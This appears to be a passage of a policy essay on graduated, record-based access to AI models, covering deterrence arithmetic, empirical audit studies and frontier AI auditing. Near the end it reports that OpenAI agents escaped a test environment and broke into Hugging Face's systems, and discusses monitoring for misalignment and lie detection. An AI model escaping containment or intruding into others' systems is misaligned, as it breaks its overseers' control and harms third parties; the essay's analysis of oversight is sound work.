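If *p* is the chance that the provider detects a single act of misuse, and the demotion starts in the following period, the threat deters a risk-neutral user when the gain *G* from that act satisfies

G ≤ p × d × D

Suppose the higher access level is worth an extra 10 a year (in thousands of dollars, say), *d* is 0.9 and the provider detects one act of misuse in five.

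| Chance of regaining the level each year | Average length of demotion | Total loss *D* | Largest gain the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 100 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 52.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 18.2 | 3.3 |

Permanent demotion would deter a user from selling a little unauthorised access for 15, but not from carrying out an attack worth 1,000. Even if the provider caught every attacker, demotion would deter only misuse worth up to 90. If the provider caught one attacker in five, the higher level would have to be worth about 556 a year to the attacker, instead of 10, to deter the attack worth 1,000.

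The table conflicts with Harrington's model, in which a better chance of return improved behaviour. That result concerned firms already under close watch, whereas for users who still have the higher level, an easy return makes demotion less frightening. The provider can reduce the conflict by fixing a minimum period of demotion and then requiring a clean audit. If return were certain after three years, the user would lose 27.1 from demotion, which would deter misuse with gains up to 4.9, and would have a reason to behave throughout. Scholz similarly concludes in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that a regulator's strategy must be both vengeful and forgiving to sustain cooperation.

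Permanent demotion can also punish honest users when auditors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan describe Joseph Greenberg's 1984 model, which has a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can leave. Compared with two groups, this reduces violations dramatically if inspectors never make mistakes. But if they sometimes find a compliant firm guilty, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. If one bad finding led to permanent demotion and 2% of honest users received a false finding each year, almost a fifth of honest users would lose the higher level within ten years.

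The value of access also depends on things unrelated to the user's conduct. If another provider or an open-weight model offers 8 of the extra 10, the user loses only 2 a year by being demoted, and even permanent demotion deters gains of no more than 3.6. Unpredictable withdrawals also weaken deterrence. Suppose users expect a 20% chance each year of permanently losing the higher level for some unrelated reason, such as a government order or an error in an identity check. Future access is then worth less to them, and the largest gain that permanent demotion can deter falls from 18 to about 5. A provider that wants users to protect their records has to convince them that a good record will keep its value.

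### Late reports and confessions

A hold can work with a much smaller penalty because the provider is certain to notice a missing report. If the next access level is worth an extra 10 a year and a missing report delays it by a year, the user loses 9 in present value. A user who wants the promotion will therefore file any report that costs less than 9 to prepare. This calculation doesn't cover false reports, which the provider may not detect.

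Providers may want to reduce penalties for users who report their own incidents, so that firms don't hide stolen logins. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) warn in *Profitable Misconduct* that such reductions can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the example above, a user who hides deliberate misuse expects to lose 18. If confessing reduces the penalty to a certain loss of 10 next year, worth 9 today, a user who can gain 12 from misuse will commit it and then confess.

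The provider can prevent this by keeping the penalty for a confessed offence at or above 20, the original loss of 100 multiplied by the one-in-five chance of detection. It could be more lenient about accidents and thefts, which the user didn't choose and doesn't profit from. But a user who sold its login may report it as stolen.

### Why newcomers start low

A demoted user might open another account. If new accounts were free and started at the top level, demotion would be no penalty, however long it lasted. The most a user can lose is the time, money and effort it takes to replace its identity and return to its old level.

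Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem on the internet, where people can discard a bad reputation by changing their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations. Anyone who starts over must then accept that treatment again, which gives people a reason to protect the reputations they have.

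This arrangement also disadvantages honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. The model has many players who meet at random, have limited lifetimes, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. Those mistakes matter because other players can't be sure whether a bad act was deliberate.

In the earlier example, suppose a new account must spend two years at the lower level. A user who replaces a demoted account then loses 10 in the first year and 9 in the second, or 19 in total. The largest gain that permanent demotion deters falls from 18 to 3.4, because nobody has to remain demoted for more than two years. A provider could lengthen the wait, but every honest newcomer would also lose 10 in the first year and, in today's terms, progressively less in each later year of the wait.

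An alternative is to charge for identities. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the model, lists payments for identifiers among the possible solutions, along with commitments that tie a person to one identifier. A fee would let honest newcomers start with more access, but it would exclude those who can't afford it, much like Shavell's minimum asset requirement. Know-your-customer checks also make new identities harder to get, but they have to cover owners and predecessor companies to work, as the American grant checks do. If users can buy old accounts with good records, the penalty for losing access can't exceed the price of a replacement account.

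Low starting levels also help reveal which users can be trusted. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They jointly decide how much is at stake, and each can cooperate or betray the other at any time. Watson shows that a strict condition on renegotiation selects a single equilibrium, in which the partners start with small stakes. In the companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the stakes in the best equilibria also generally start small and grow over time. The partners' behavior quickly distinguishes the trustworthy from the untrustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however suspicious they were at first.

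This result is encouraging for a provider with no information about its applicants. It can offer each one a little access, and those with no interest in a long relationship may cheat while the stakes are low. AI access differs from Watson's model, though, because the provider usually sets the levels alone. Users can't negotiate a slower or faster path, and they also doubt whether the provider will keep its commitments.

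### The patient betrayer

An untrustworthy user will cheat early only if waiting isn't worth it. Suppose that misuse would bring the user *G*₁ at its present level and *G*₂ at a higher level that it can reach in *k* years. Leaving aside the costs of waiting and the risk of detection, the user prefers to wait if

dᵏ × G₂ > G₁

With *d* at 0.9, a user will wait a year for any level at which misuse is worth at least 12% more. If misuse is worth 5 now and 1,000 at the top level, the user will wait up to 50 years. The provider therefore learns little about its most dangerous users when the jumps between levels are large, because those users have every reason to behave until they reach the top. The step from Daybreak's Blue level to Red is one such jump, and an attacker with a realistic chance of reaching Red would be foolish to risk it by misusing Blue.

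Having to wait also does little to deter an attacker. An attack worth 1,000 in ten years is worth 349 today. If the attacker spends 10 a year on a respectable front company, the company costs 65 in today's terms, which still leaves a net gain of about 280. A front company with real clients might even make a profit.

Patience makes the problem worse. If *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, permanent demotion deters misuse that gains up to 198 instead of 18, so an honest firm with long-term plans becomes much more careful. But today's value of the attack in ten years also rises, from 349 to 904, so a patient attacker becomes more willing to build a good record as a disguise.

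The provider can't use audit history to distinguish an honest user from an attacker who is waiting for more access, because both behave the same way until the attacker misuses the model. The provider could increase access in smaller steps, for example by first allowing users to test only a few named systems with the strong model, and adding others gradually. An attacker might then have to choose between a small gain now and a slightly larger one later. This works for capabilities that the provider can divide up, but less well if a single session with the strong model is enough to do the damage.

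At the top level, the provider has to rely on stopping the attack itself. Suppose that its monitoring blocks a fraction *s* of attempts before they succeed, that everyone it blocks loses access permanently, and that it never identifies the others. An attempt doesn't pay if

(1 − s) × 1,000 ≤ s × 90

The monitoring would have to block about 92% of attempts. Almost all of the deterrence would come from the high risk of failure, since losing access is a small loss to the attacker by comparison. Criminal penalties could lower that percentage, but only for attackers the police can identify and arrest.

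### Users who will soon stop needing access

Everyone so far expects to want access for a long time. A firm that is about to close, or a research team in the last months of its project, has less to lose. With *n* years of need remaining after the current one, the loss from permanent demotion is

D = d_v(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

In the example, the threat of permanent demotion deters misuse worth up to 11.7 to a user that will need access for ten more years. The limit falls to 4.9 with three years left and 1.8 with one. A user in its final year has no future access to lose, so the threat does not deter it. Scholz makes the same point about regulated firms, which cooperate only if they care enough about future inspections to give up a quick profit. A country that has already imported all the advanced chips it expects to need likewise has nothing to lose, unless the exporter can disable the chips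 or withhold something else.

An employee's stake in keeping access may also end sooner than the firm's. A manager who expects a bonus this year and a new job next year may gain from misuse even if the company later loses its access. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often weaken penalties aimed at companies, and even penalties aimed at the managers themselves. A provider could attach part of the record to the people who run an account, so that it stays with them when they change employers. Managers would then have a longer-term reason to avoid misuse, but the record would also follow people who had little control over what their firm did.

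A deposit is a simpler way to deter misuse by users whose access is about to end. If the provider holds 50 until it completes a final audit a year later, and still detects one act of misuse in five, the deposit adds 9 to the expected penalty. The size of the deposit doesn't depend on how long the user will need access, so it still deters misuse in the last year. But a deposit large enough to deter a serious attack would exclude most small firms, and a user that secretly plans to leave won't announce it, so the provider would have to collect the money at the start.

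### Deterring, screening out and limiting damage

Fewer incidents under a graduated scheme wouldn't prove that the threat of demotion had deterred anyone, because the scheme could also have kept dangerous users out or given them too little access to cause much harm. Becker makes a similar distinction about prison, which would reduce crime even if the threat of it deterred no one, because people can't commit most offences while they are locked up.

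A provider can screen users, deter misuse or limit damage without doing the other two. If it checks every applicant's background and then gives full access with no further audits, it screens users but has little to threaten them with. If it gives everyone full access and permanently bans verified individuals whom it catches misusing that access, it deters some users without screening anyone in advance. A low limit on what all users can do, whatever their record, reduces the damage from misuse but gives nobody a reason to behave better.

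Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are willing to misuse its models. Twelve would do it for a gain of 10 each. Permanent demotion deters them, but an average demotion of two years doesn't. Five others are impatient and attempt an attack every year from the lowest level. If each attack has a one-in-five chance of being detected, the provider will catch about two-thirds of them within five years, so screening by conduct is slow unless audits are frequent. In the meantime, the low level limits what they can do. The last three wait for the top level, and neither the threat of demotion nor the audit history affects them.

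The threat of losing access doesn't deter someone who steals an account, because the thief has no record with the provider and loses nothing when the account is demoted. It may still lead the owner to protect the login better. The account's access level determines how much the thief can do before someone notices, so accounts that have earned the top level through a good record are the most worth stealing.

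To test whether a scheme deters misuse, a provider could randomly choose some existing users, tell them it will audit them more often, and leave their access unchanged. If they then misused the models less than other users did, deterrence would be the likely reason, because the provider would not have removed anyone or restricted what they could do. The provider would have to count incidents the same way for both groups, since more frequent audits also uncover more misuse.

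## Has record-based treatment changed behaviour where it was tried?

Brazil has run an experiment much like the test of deterrence just described. In May 2009 the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later, which raised each one's chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) report in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that the warning cut the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

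That experiment changed only the risk of an audit. Graduated access also relies on escalating penalties, holds and the promise of more access later. Researchers have studied versions of these in factories, village road projects and small loans, and most studies found that behaviour improved, usually modestly. Foreign aid is the main exception, because donors often kept paying governments that ignored the aid's conditions.

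### American factories under closer watch

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air pollution law using something close to Harrington's two groups. A plant that breaks the rules becomes a "regular violator". If its violations are serious or repeated, the agency can make it a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), estimates the effects of this escalation using data on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

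| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters with an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine per quarter | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Quarters with a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Quarters with a large investment in cleaner equipment | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

A plant leaves the high-priority group only after it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would never have put it there. This resembles a hold, except that the plant can keep operating. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that entered the group in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a pressure leak. The next year, the refinery received a doubled fine for a small release because it was in the group. It made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

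The dirtiest plants are the most likely to be in the right-hand column, so the table can't show whether the scrutiny works. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest in repairs or accept more inspections and fines. They used plants' actual choices to estimate what each outcome costs a plant. In the simpler version of the model, an investment costs as much as a $480,000 fine, and a quarter in the high-priority group costs as much as a $10,900 fine, on top of any real fines.

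Blundell and colleagues then simulated an agency that fines all violators alike. They found that if it collected the same total in fines as before, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its original level, it would have to collect 519% more in fines.

Escalation helps because repairs cost some plants more than others, and the agency can't set fines according to those costs. Plants with cheap repairs make them while their fines are still low, and those with expensive repairs wait until they reach the high-priority group, where the fines are high enough to justify the expense. With uniform fines, many plants with expensive repairs would never make them. In Blundell and colleagues' working paper, uniform fines would raise the share of plants in the high-priority group from 1.3% to about 30%.

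The size of the effect depends heavily on how much costs differ between plants. When the working paper assumes that all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raises damage by only about 21%, and the margin of error includes zero. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators reduces damage by less than 3%.

In the model, violations happen by chance, and the plant decides only whether to fix the cause. The results therefore support an AI provider escalating pressure on a user who is slow to fix a security fault, but they offer little evidence about a user who is planning to misuse an AI model.

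### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More inspections don't necessarily produce much more compliance. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. A summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, says the study covered 960 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others.

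Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that plants in the group with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards as plants in the comparison group. But the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random inspections seldom reached one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the average inspection cost a plant in the extra-inspection group about half as much as it cost a plant in the comparison group.

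When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it suspects. Half of all plants get less than one of these discretionary inspections a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

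These results favour using audit history to decide whom to audit next. A provider with 50 auditors and 5,000 customers would probably prevent more misuse by concentrating on customers with past violations or strange login patterns than by choosing customers at random. It would still need some random audits, because a patient attacker with a clean record would never be selected otherwise. The Gujarat experiment also shows that audit findings have limited effect without consequences. A provider that records a violation but leaves the user's access unchanged may gain little more than the regulator did from its extra citations.

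### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of audits on Indonesia's village infrastructure programme, which already paid in tranches. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. The programme released 40% of the money at the start, 40% later and then the last 20%. Before each later tranche, the building team had to account for its spending at an open village meeting and get the meeting's approval for its report. A village also had to present final accounts before it could take part the following year.

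Olken measured how much money had gone missing by comparing each village's official accounts with an estimate of what its road had really cost. Engineers dug ten samples from each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and his team surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. The team also built four short roads of its own to learn how much material normally disappears during construction.

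In villages with the usual 4% chance of a government audit, about 28% of the road money was missing, despite the tranches and the meetings. Only 30 to 50 people normally attended a meeting, most of them from the village elite, and they couldn't see how much rock lay under the surface. An AI provider that lifts a hold as soon as a usage report arrives likewise can't tell whether the report is accurate unless it audits it afterwards.

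Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of the villages that auditors would certainly come. In those villages about 19% of the road money was missing, 8.5 percentage points less than in the others. The size of this reduction is somewhat uncertain. When Olken compared only villages in the same district and at similar stages of the programme, it shrank to 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When he included culverts and other small works, the reduction was about nine points in either comparison.

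The threat of the audit seems to have caused most of the change in behaviour. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards, when it was too late to correct anything.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money was missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, mostly breaches of procedure. Half the villages had kept their daily ledgers incorrectly, and 38% hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Evidence like this can embarrass an official but rarely supports a prosecution. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money was missing in those villages. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a head who wanted another term had more to lose.

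The audits also changed behaviour that the auditors didn't check. Officials facing an audit gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives. This may have been another way to profit from the project, though Olken notes that relatives might have been more reliable workers. Similarly, if an auditor examines only what a firm does with a hosted AI model, the firm can move its questionable work to an open-weight model on its own machines.

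Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the spending by sending out hundreds of invitations to each meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average effect on missing money was small. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista built on his experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that the invitations had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can rely on an effective outside auditor. A provider that depends on a customer's employees to report misuse would need to check whether they report less after it introduces audits.

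### Mayors who have been audited before

Each village in Olken's experiment went through only one project, so the experiment can't show how an audit affects later conduct, but Brazil's audit programme can. Since 2003 the federal audit office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. The auditors examine how the local government spent federal money over the previous three or four years. By early 2015 the office had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

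Avis and colleagues compared municipalities undergoing a repeat audit with others that the same lottery had selected for the first time. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities they had visited before. An earlier audit had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as poor record-keeping. This makes sense if audits deter deliberate rule-breaking but don't make a disorganised office more competent. The American approach looks more promising for honest mistakes, because regulators name a fault and keep up the pressure until the plant has fixed it.

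The lottery ignored past results, so a municipality with a bad audit was no more likely to be audited again than one with a good audit. The reduction in corruption therefore can't have come from later lotteries treating bad records more harshly. Avis and colleagues think mayors learned from experience that audits were likely and had consequences. An audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or corruption conviction by about 20%. In their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction.

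Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media. AI providers could publish the demotions they impose, with names removed if necessary, so that one audit influences many users.

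The improvement may not last. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the effect faded by later rounds of audits. But they point out that Brazilian mayors can't predict when the next audit will come.

Audits may also have less effect on staff than on the people in charge. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in the same Brazilian programme. They found short-run improvement only in management practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though the audits were effective at removing corrupt politicians. In an AI scheme, a demotion might worry a firm's directors more than it worries an employee who shares a password.

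### Borrowers who want another loan

Small lenders rely on the same threat as graduated access, since a borrower who defaults may not get another loan. The threat is weak if the borrower can reapply under a different name. *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012) tested what happens in Malawi when a lender can recognise past customers.

At the time, the lender relied on its loan officers to remember who had defaulted. The typical officer had been at the branch for only two years and handled more than 100 loans in this project alone. Giné and colleagues visited 214 clubs of farmers who wanted loans to grow paprika. They told every club that defaulters would lose access to credit and that reliable borrowers could get larger loans. In half the clubs, chosen at random, they also took fingerprints, then rescanned one farmer's thumb to show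 that the computer could bring up the farmer's name.

1,147 farmers borrowed an average of $117. Giné and colleagues used characteristics such as age and willingness to take risks to predict who was likely to default. Among the riskiest fifth, borrowers who had not been fingerprinted repaid 66.7% of what they owed, while those who had been repaid 92.2%. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among the other borrowers. Fingerprinted farmers chose smaller loans, and the riskiest ones also diverted less of their seed and fertiliser to other crops.

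Both groups had heard the same warning about losing future credit, so the difference came from whether borrowers believed it. This is good evidence for tying access to a verified identity, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms recommends. The farmers also had few other places to borrow. Only 6.7% had taken any formal loan in the previous year, and this lender was the largest source of such loans. An AI user who can switch to another provider has less reason to protect its record.

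Rewards, like threats, can change behaviour. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200% interest a year. They mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment histories, and 4,348 borrowed. After these borrowers had signed the paperwork, the lender told a randomly chosen 47% that they would keep their current interest rate on any new loans for a year if they repaid on time. For most borrowers that rate was discounted, by an average of 3.5 percentage points a month. Those who received the promise defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure of default.

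All the borrowers had agreed to borrow before hearing of the reward, so it must have changed their behaviour rather than attracted more reliable customers. Each additional percentage point off the monthly rate on future loans reduced default by about 4%.

Both experiments support the idea that people behave better to protect future access. But everyone in Karlan and Zinman's sample had already repaid earlier loans, so it left out the kind of users a provider would worry about most. The lender's first-time borrowers normally defaulted twice as often as its repeat borrowers.

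Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied new customers at a digital lender in Africa that offers larger loans to customers who repay. Because of small differences in the lender's rules, some new customers received larger first loans than similar customers did, and they were more likely to default. This fits Watson's argument for starting with small stakes, but larger loans are also harder to repay, so some of the borrowers who defaulted may have been honest.

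Lenders know on the due date whether a borrower has paid, so the lending results apply better to holds than to hidden misuse. If the lender in Malawi had detected only one default in five, fingerprinting borrowers would probably have deterred far fewer of them from defaulting.

### Aid donors who kept paying

From the 1980s, international lenders and donors offered poor countries money in return for economic reforms. Villanger (2003) lists five studies published between 1989 and 2000 that found these conditions failed. He asks why governments that badly needed the money didn't comply when they risked losing it.

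Governments that ignored the conditions on their aid did so partly because they didn't expect to lose it. A donor usually sets aside money for a particular country and then attaches conditions. If the government ignores them, the donor's officials still have a budget to spend, and withholding the money hurts poor people who had no say. Companies that stand to profit from the aid may also lobby for its release. The donor therefore often has more reasons to pay than to refuse, and a government that understands this can safely ignore the conditions.

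The people harmed by a bad decision also have little influence over it. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, notes that the taxpayers who fund aid and the people it is meant to help live in different countries, so normal feedback about performance breaks down and, in practice, nobody is accountable for the results. Similarly, if a customer uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients may have no dealings with either the customer or the model's provider.

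An AI provider loses revenue when it enforces its own rules. Suppose a customer who pays 10,000 a month owes the provider a report and has applied for an upgrade priced at another 5,000 a month. Withholding the upgrade until the report arrives costs the provider 5,000 a month, while banning the customer costs it 15,000. The provider is therefore more likely to withhold the upgrade than to ban the customer, but it may still waive the hold for a customer a hundred times larger. A government that expects investment in return for chips has a similar reason to overlook a missed security inspection.

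Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposes giving donors a reason to enforce their conditions. A donor would commit its money to a group of countries and divide it based on how well each performed. Suppose it has 100 million for two countries. Under the usual system, it promises 50 million to each, and if one fails to reform, the donor must either pay anyway or leave the money unspent. Under Svensson's system, it can move 20 million to the country that did better. It still spends its whole budget, and the money probably does more good.

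This would work well for chips and computing time when demand exceeds supply, because a provider that refuses one buyer can sell to another. It would work less well for access to a hosted model, where refusing one customer may free up some computing time but doesn't necessarily bring in a replacement. Ranking users against one another also means that the least bad user gets promoted even when all of them have a bad year, and that some miss out even when all of them do well.

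Conditions on aid have sometimes worked. Under programmes with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, Mauritius cut public spending, introduced a value-added tax and kept wage rises below inflation. One explanation for such cases is that aid helps elected governments stay in office more than it helps autocrats, so elected governments have more to lose if it stops. Even then, the donor's threat to withhold aid has to be believable. If Brazilian mayors became more honest when they heard about a neighbour's audit, AI users could become less careful when they hear that a provider excused a large customer's unmet obligations. A provider could reduce this risk by making the hold on access automatic, as the Philippine rule on cash advances does, and by publishing any exceptions.

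### Small violations and catastrophes

Almost all of this evidence concerns common, moderately harmful problems, such as missed payments, padded accounts and leaking valves. The people involved had fairly little to gain. A farmer in Malawi who defaulted could keep about $117 and might lose years of credit. None of these experiments included an attacker who stood to gain a hundred times what access was worth.

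Rare events are also extremely hard to study this way. Suppose 20% of users file a late report each year and a provider wants to test whether a hold cuts this to 10%. It would need about 200 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If instead one user in 10,000 attempted a catastrophic attack each year, and the provider wanted to test whether the threat of demotion halves that rate, it would need about 470,000 users in each group, far more than the roughly 200 partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June 2026.

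A provider could instead count smaller warning signs, such as shared passwords, attempts to get around safeguards, and sessions outside the declared purpose. But a patient attacker would avoid these too, so a drop in the count wouldn't guarantee fewer attacks.

Developers can still learn a lot about frequent misuse from their own users. They could measure how many banned customers return under new names, and whether vetted customers break the rules less often than similar customers who are still waiting for approval. OpenAI could also compare account thefts before and after its 1 October 2026 security deadline for individual Daybreak members, but the result would be hard to interpret because the deadline applied to everyone at once and the company released new models that autumn. If it had randomly given half the members an extra three months, it could have separated the effect of the security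 keys from everything else that changed.

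## What can an AI audit or a usage record prove?

An AI provider deciding whether to give a customer a stronger model might have an audit of the customer's security and a log of what the customer asked the model to do. Such evidence is rarely as clear as a missed loan payment. If the customer develops its own AI models, a cloud company or chip seller might also want an audit of how safely the customer builds and runs them.

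These records are evidence of different things. A developer can follow all its safety rules while one of its customers plans an attack, and a customer with excellent security can still use a model to do harm. The usage log comes closest to showing misuse, but it is hard to interpret because attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same things.

### Four levels of assurance for developers

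*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. At higher levels, the auditor stays longer, sees more and relies less on the company's own statements.

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The audit can uncover dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests. It can't establish whether staff do what the documents describe, and the auditor would miss a model the company hadn't mentioned.

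At AAL-2, the auditor spends months at the company, repeats some of its internal tests, interviews staff and reads the records of release decisions. The auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers are using. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 is a multi-year commitment that gives the auditor full access to every model and the authority to examine anything. The auditor tracks the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, so even a company determined to cheat would struggle to hide a fairly small run. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

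| Level | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
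| AAL-3 | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without more research. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

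A compute provider could ask for a higher assurance level as a developer's allocation grows. If the next allocation depends on the developer having no secret projects, an AAL-1 report doesn't help, because at that level the auditor takes the company's word that it has none.

### How much the auditor has to see

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho studied how much access auditors need by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the target model's internal workings it could see, and measured how well each combination performed on three tasks.

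The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common test of fairness. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access did. An auditor who wants this sort of statistic could therefore accept less access in exchange for more queries.

That trade works badly when the auditor suspects cheating. In the second task, a developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Deeper access was decisive here, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most.

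In the third task, the networks had to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while extra queries and larger networks helped modestly. Larger networks also helped detect kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, but deeper access didn't always help.

The first two tasks used small models that Goyal and colleagues had built, so the results are a rough guide to auditing a frontier model. Their paper also describes a real investigation with much less access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and they had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Researchers with that level of access might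 answer the seven questions well, but their findings wouldn't justify a general statement that the company is safe.

### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits begin in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

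The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, including how the company assesses catastrophic risk and protects its model weights, but the company writes most of the details. A developer that promises less will therefore pass more easily. Anyone using these audits to compare two developers would also have to read both frameworks.

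Law firms' summaries disagree about how much of the audit reports Illinois officials will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that officials will get the full reports and the public redacted summaries. Hunton says officials will also get redacted summaries. If Hunton is right, an official may be unable to tell whether a missing passage concerned a trade secret or a serious fault.

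TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses whether enough auditors are available, but two competent firms could still disagree about whether the same developer had passed.

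According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

These audits concern developers. They may show whether a company has a sound process for vetting its customers, but they don't create a record for any particular customer. Even auditors with unusually deep access may never see what customers do. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like that of its own risk assessment staff, but they can't see customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

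### Agreeing with the conclusion but doubting the evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

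Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had suggested. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during its check before publication.

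A scheme that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would probably record this review as a pass, which would hide the most useful part of the finding. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the finding may no longer hold once the company trains a more capable one, even if it follows every safety procedure as before. An audit history therefore needs to include the auditor's reasons and the strength of the evidence.

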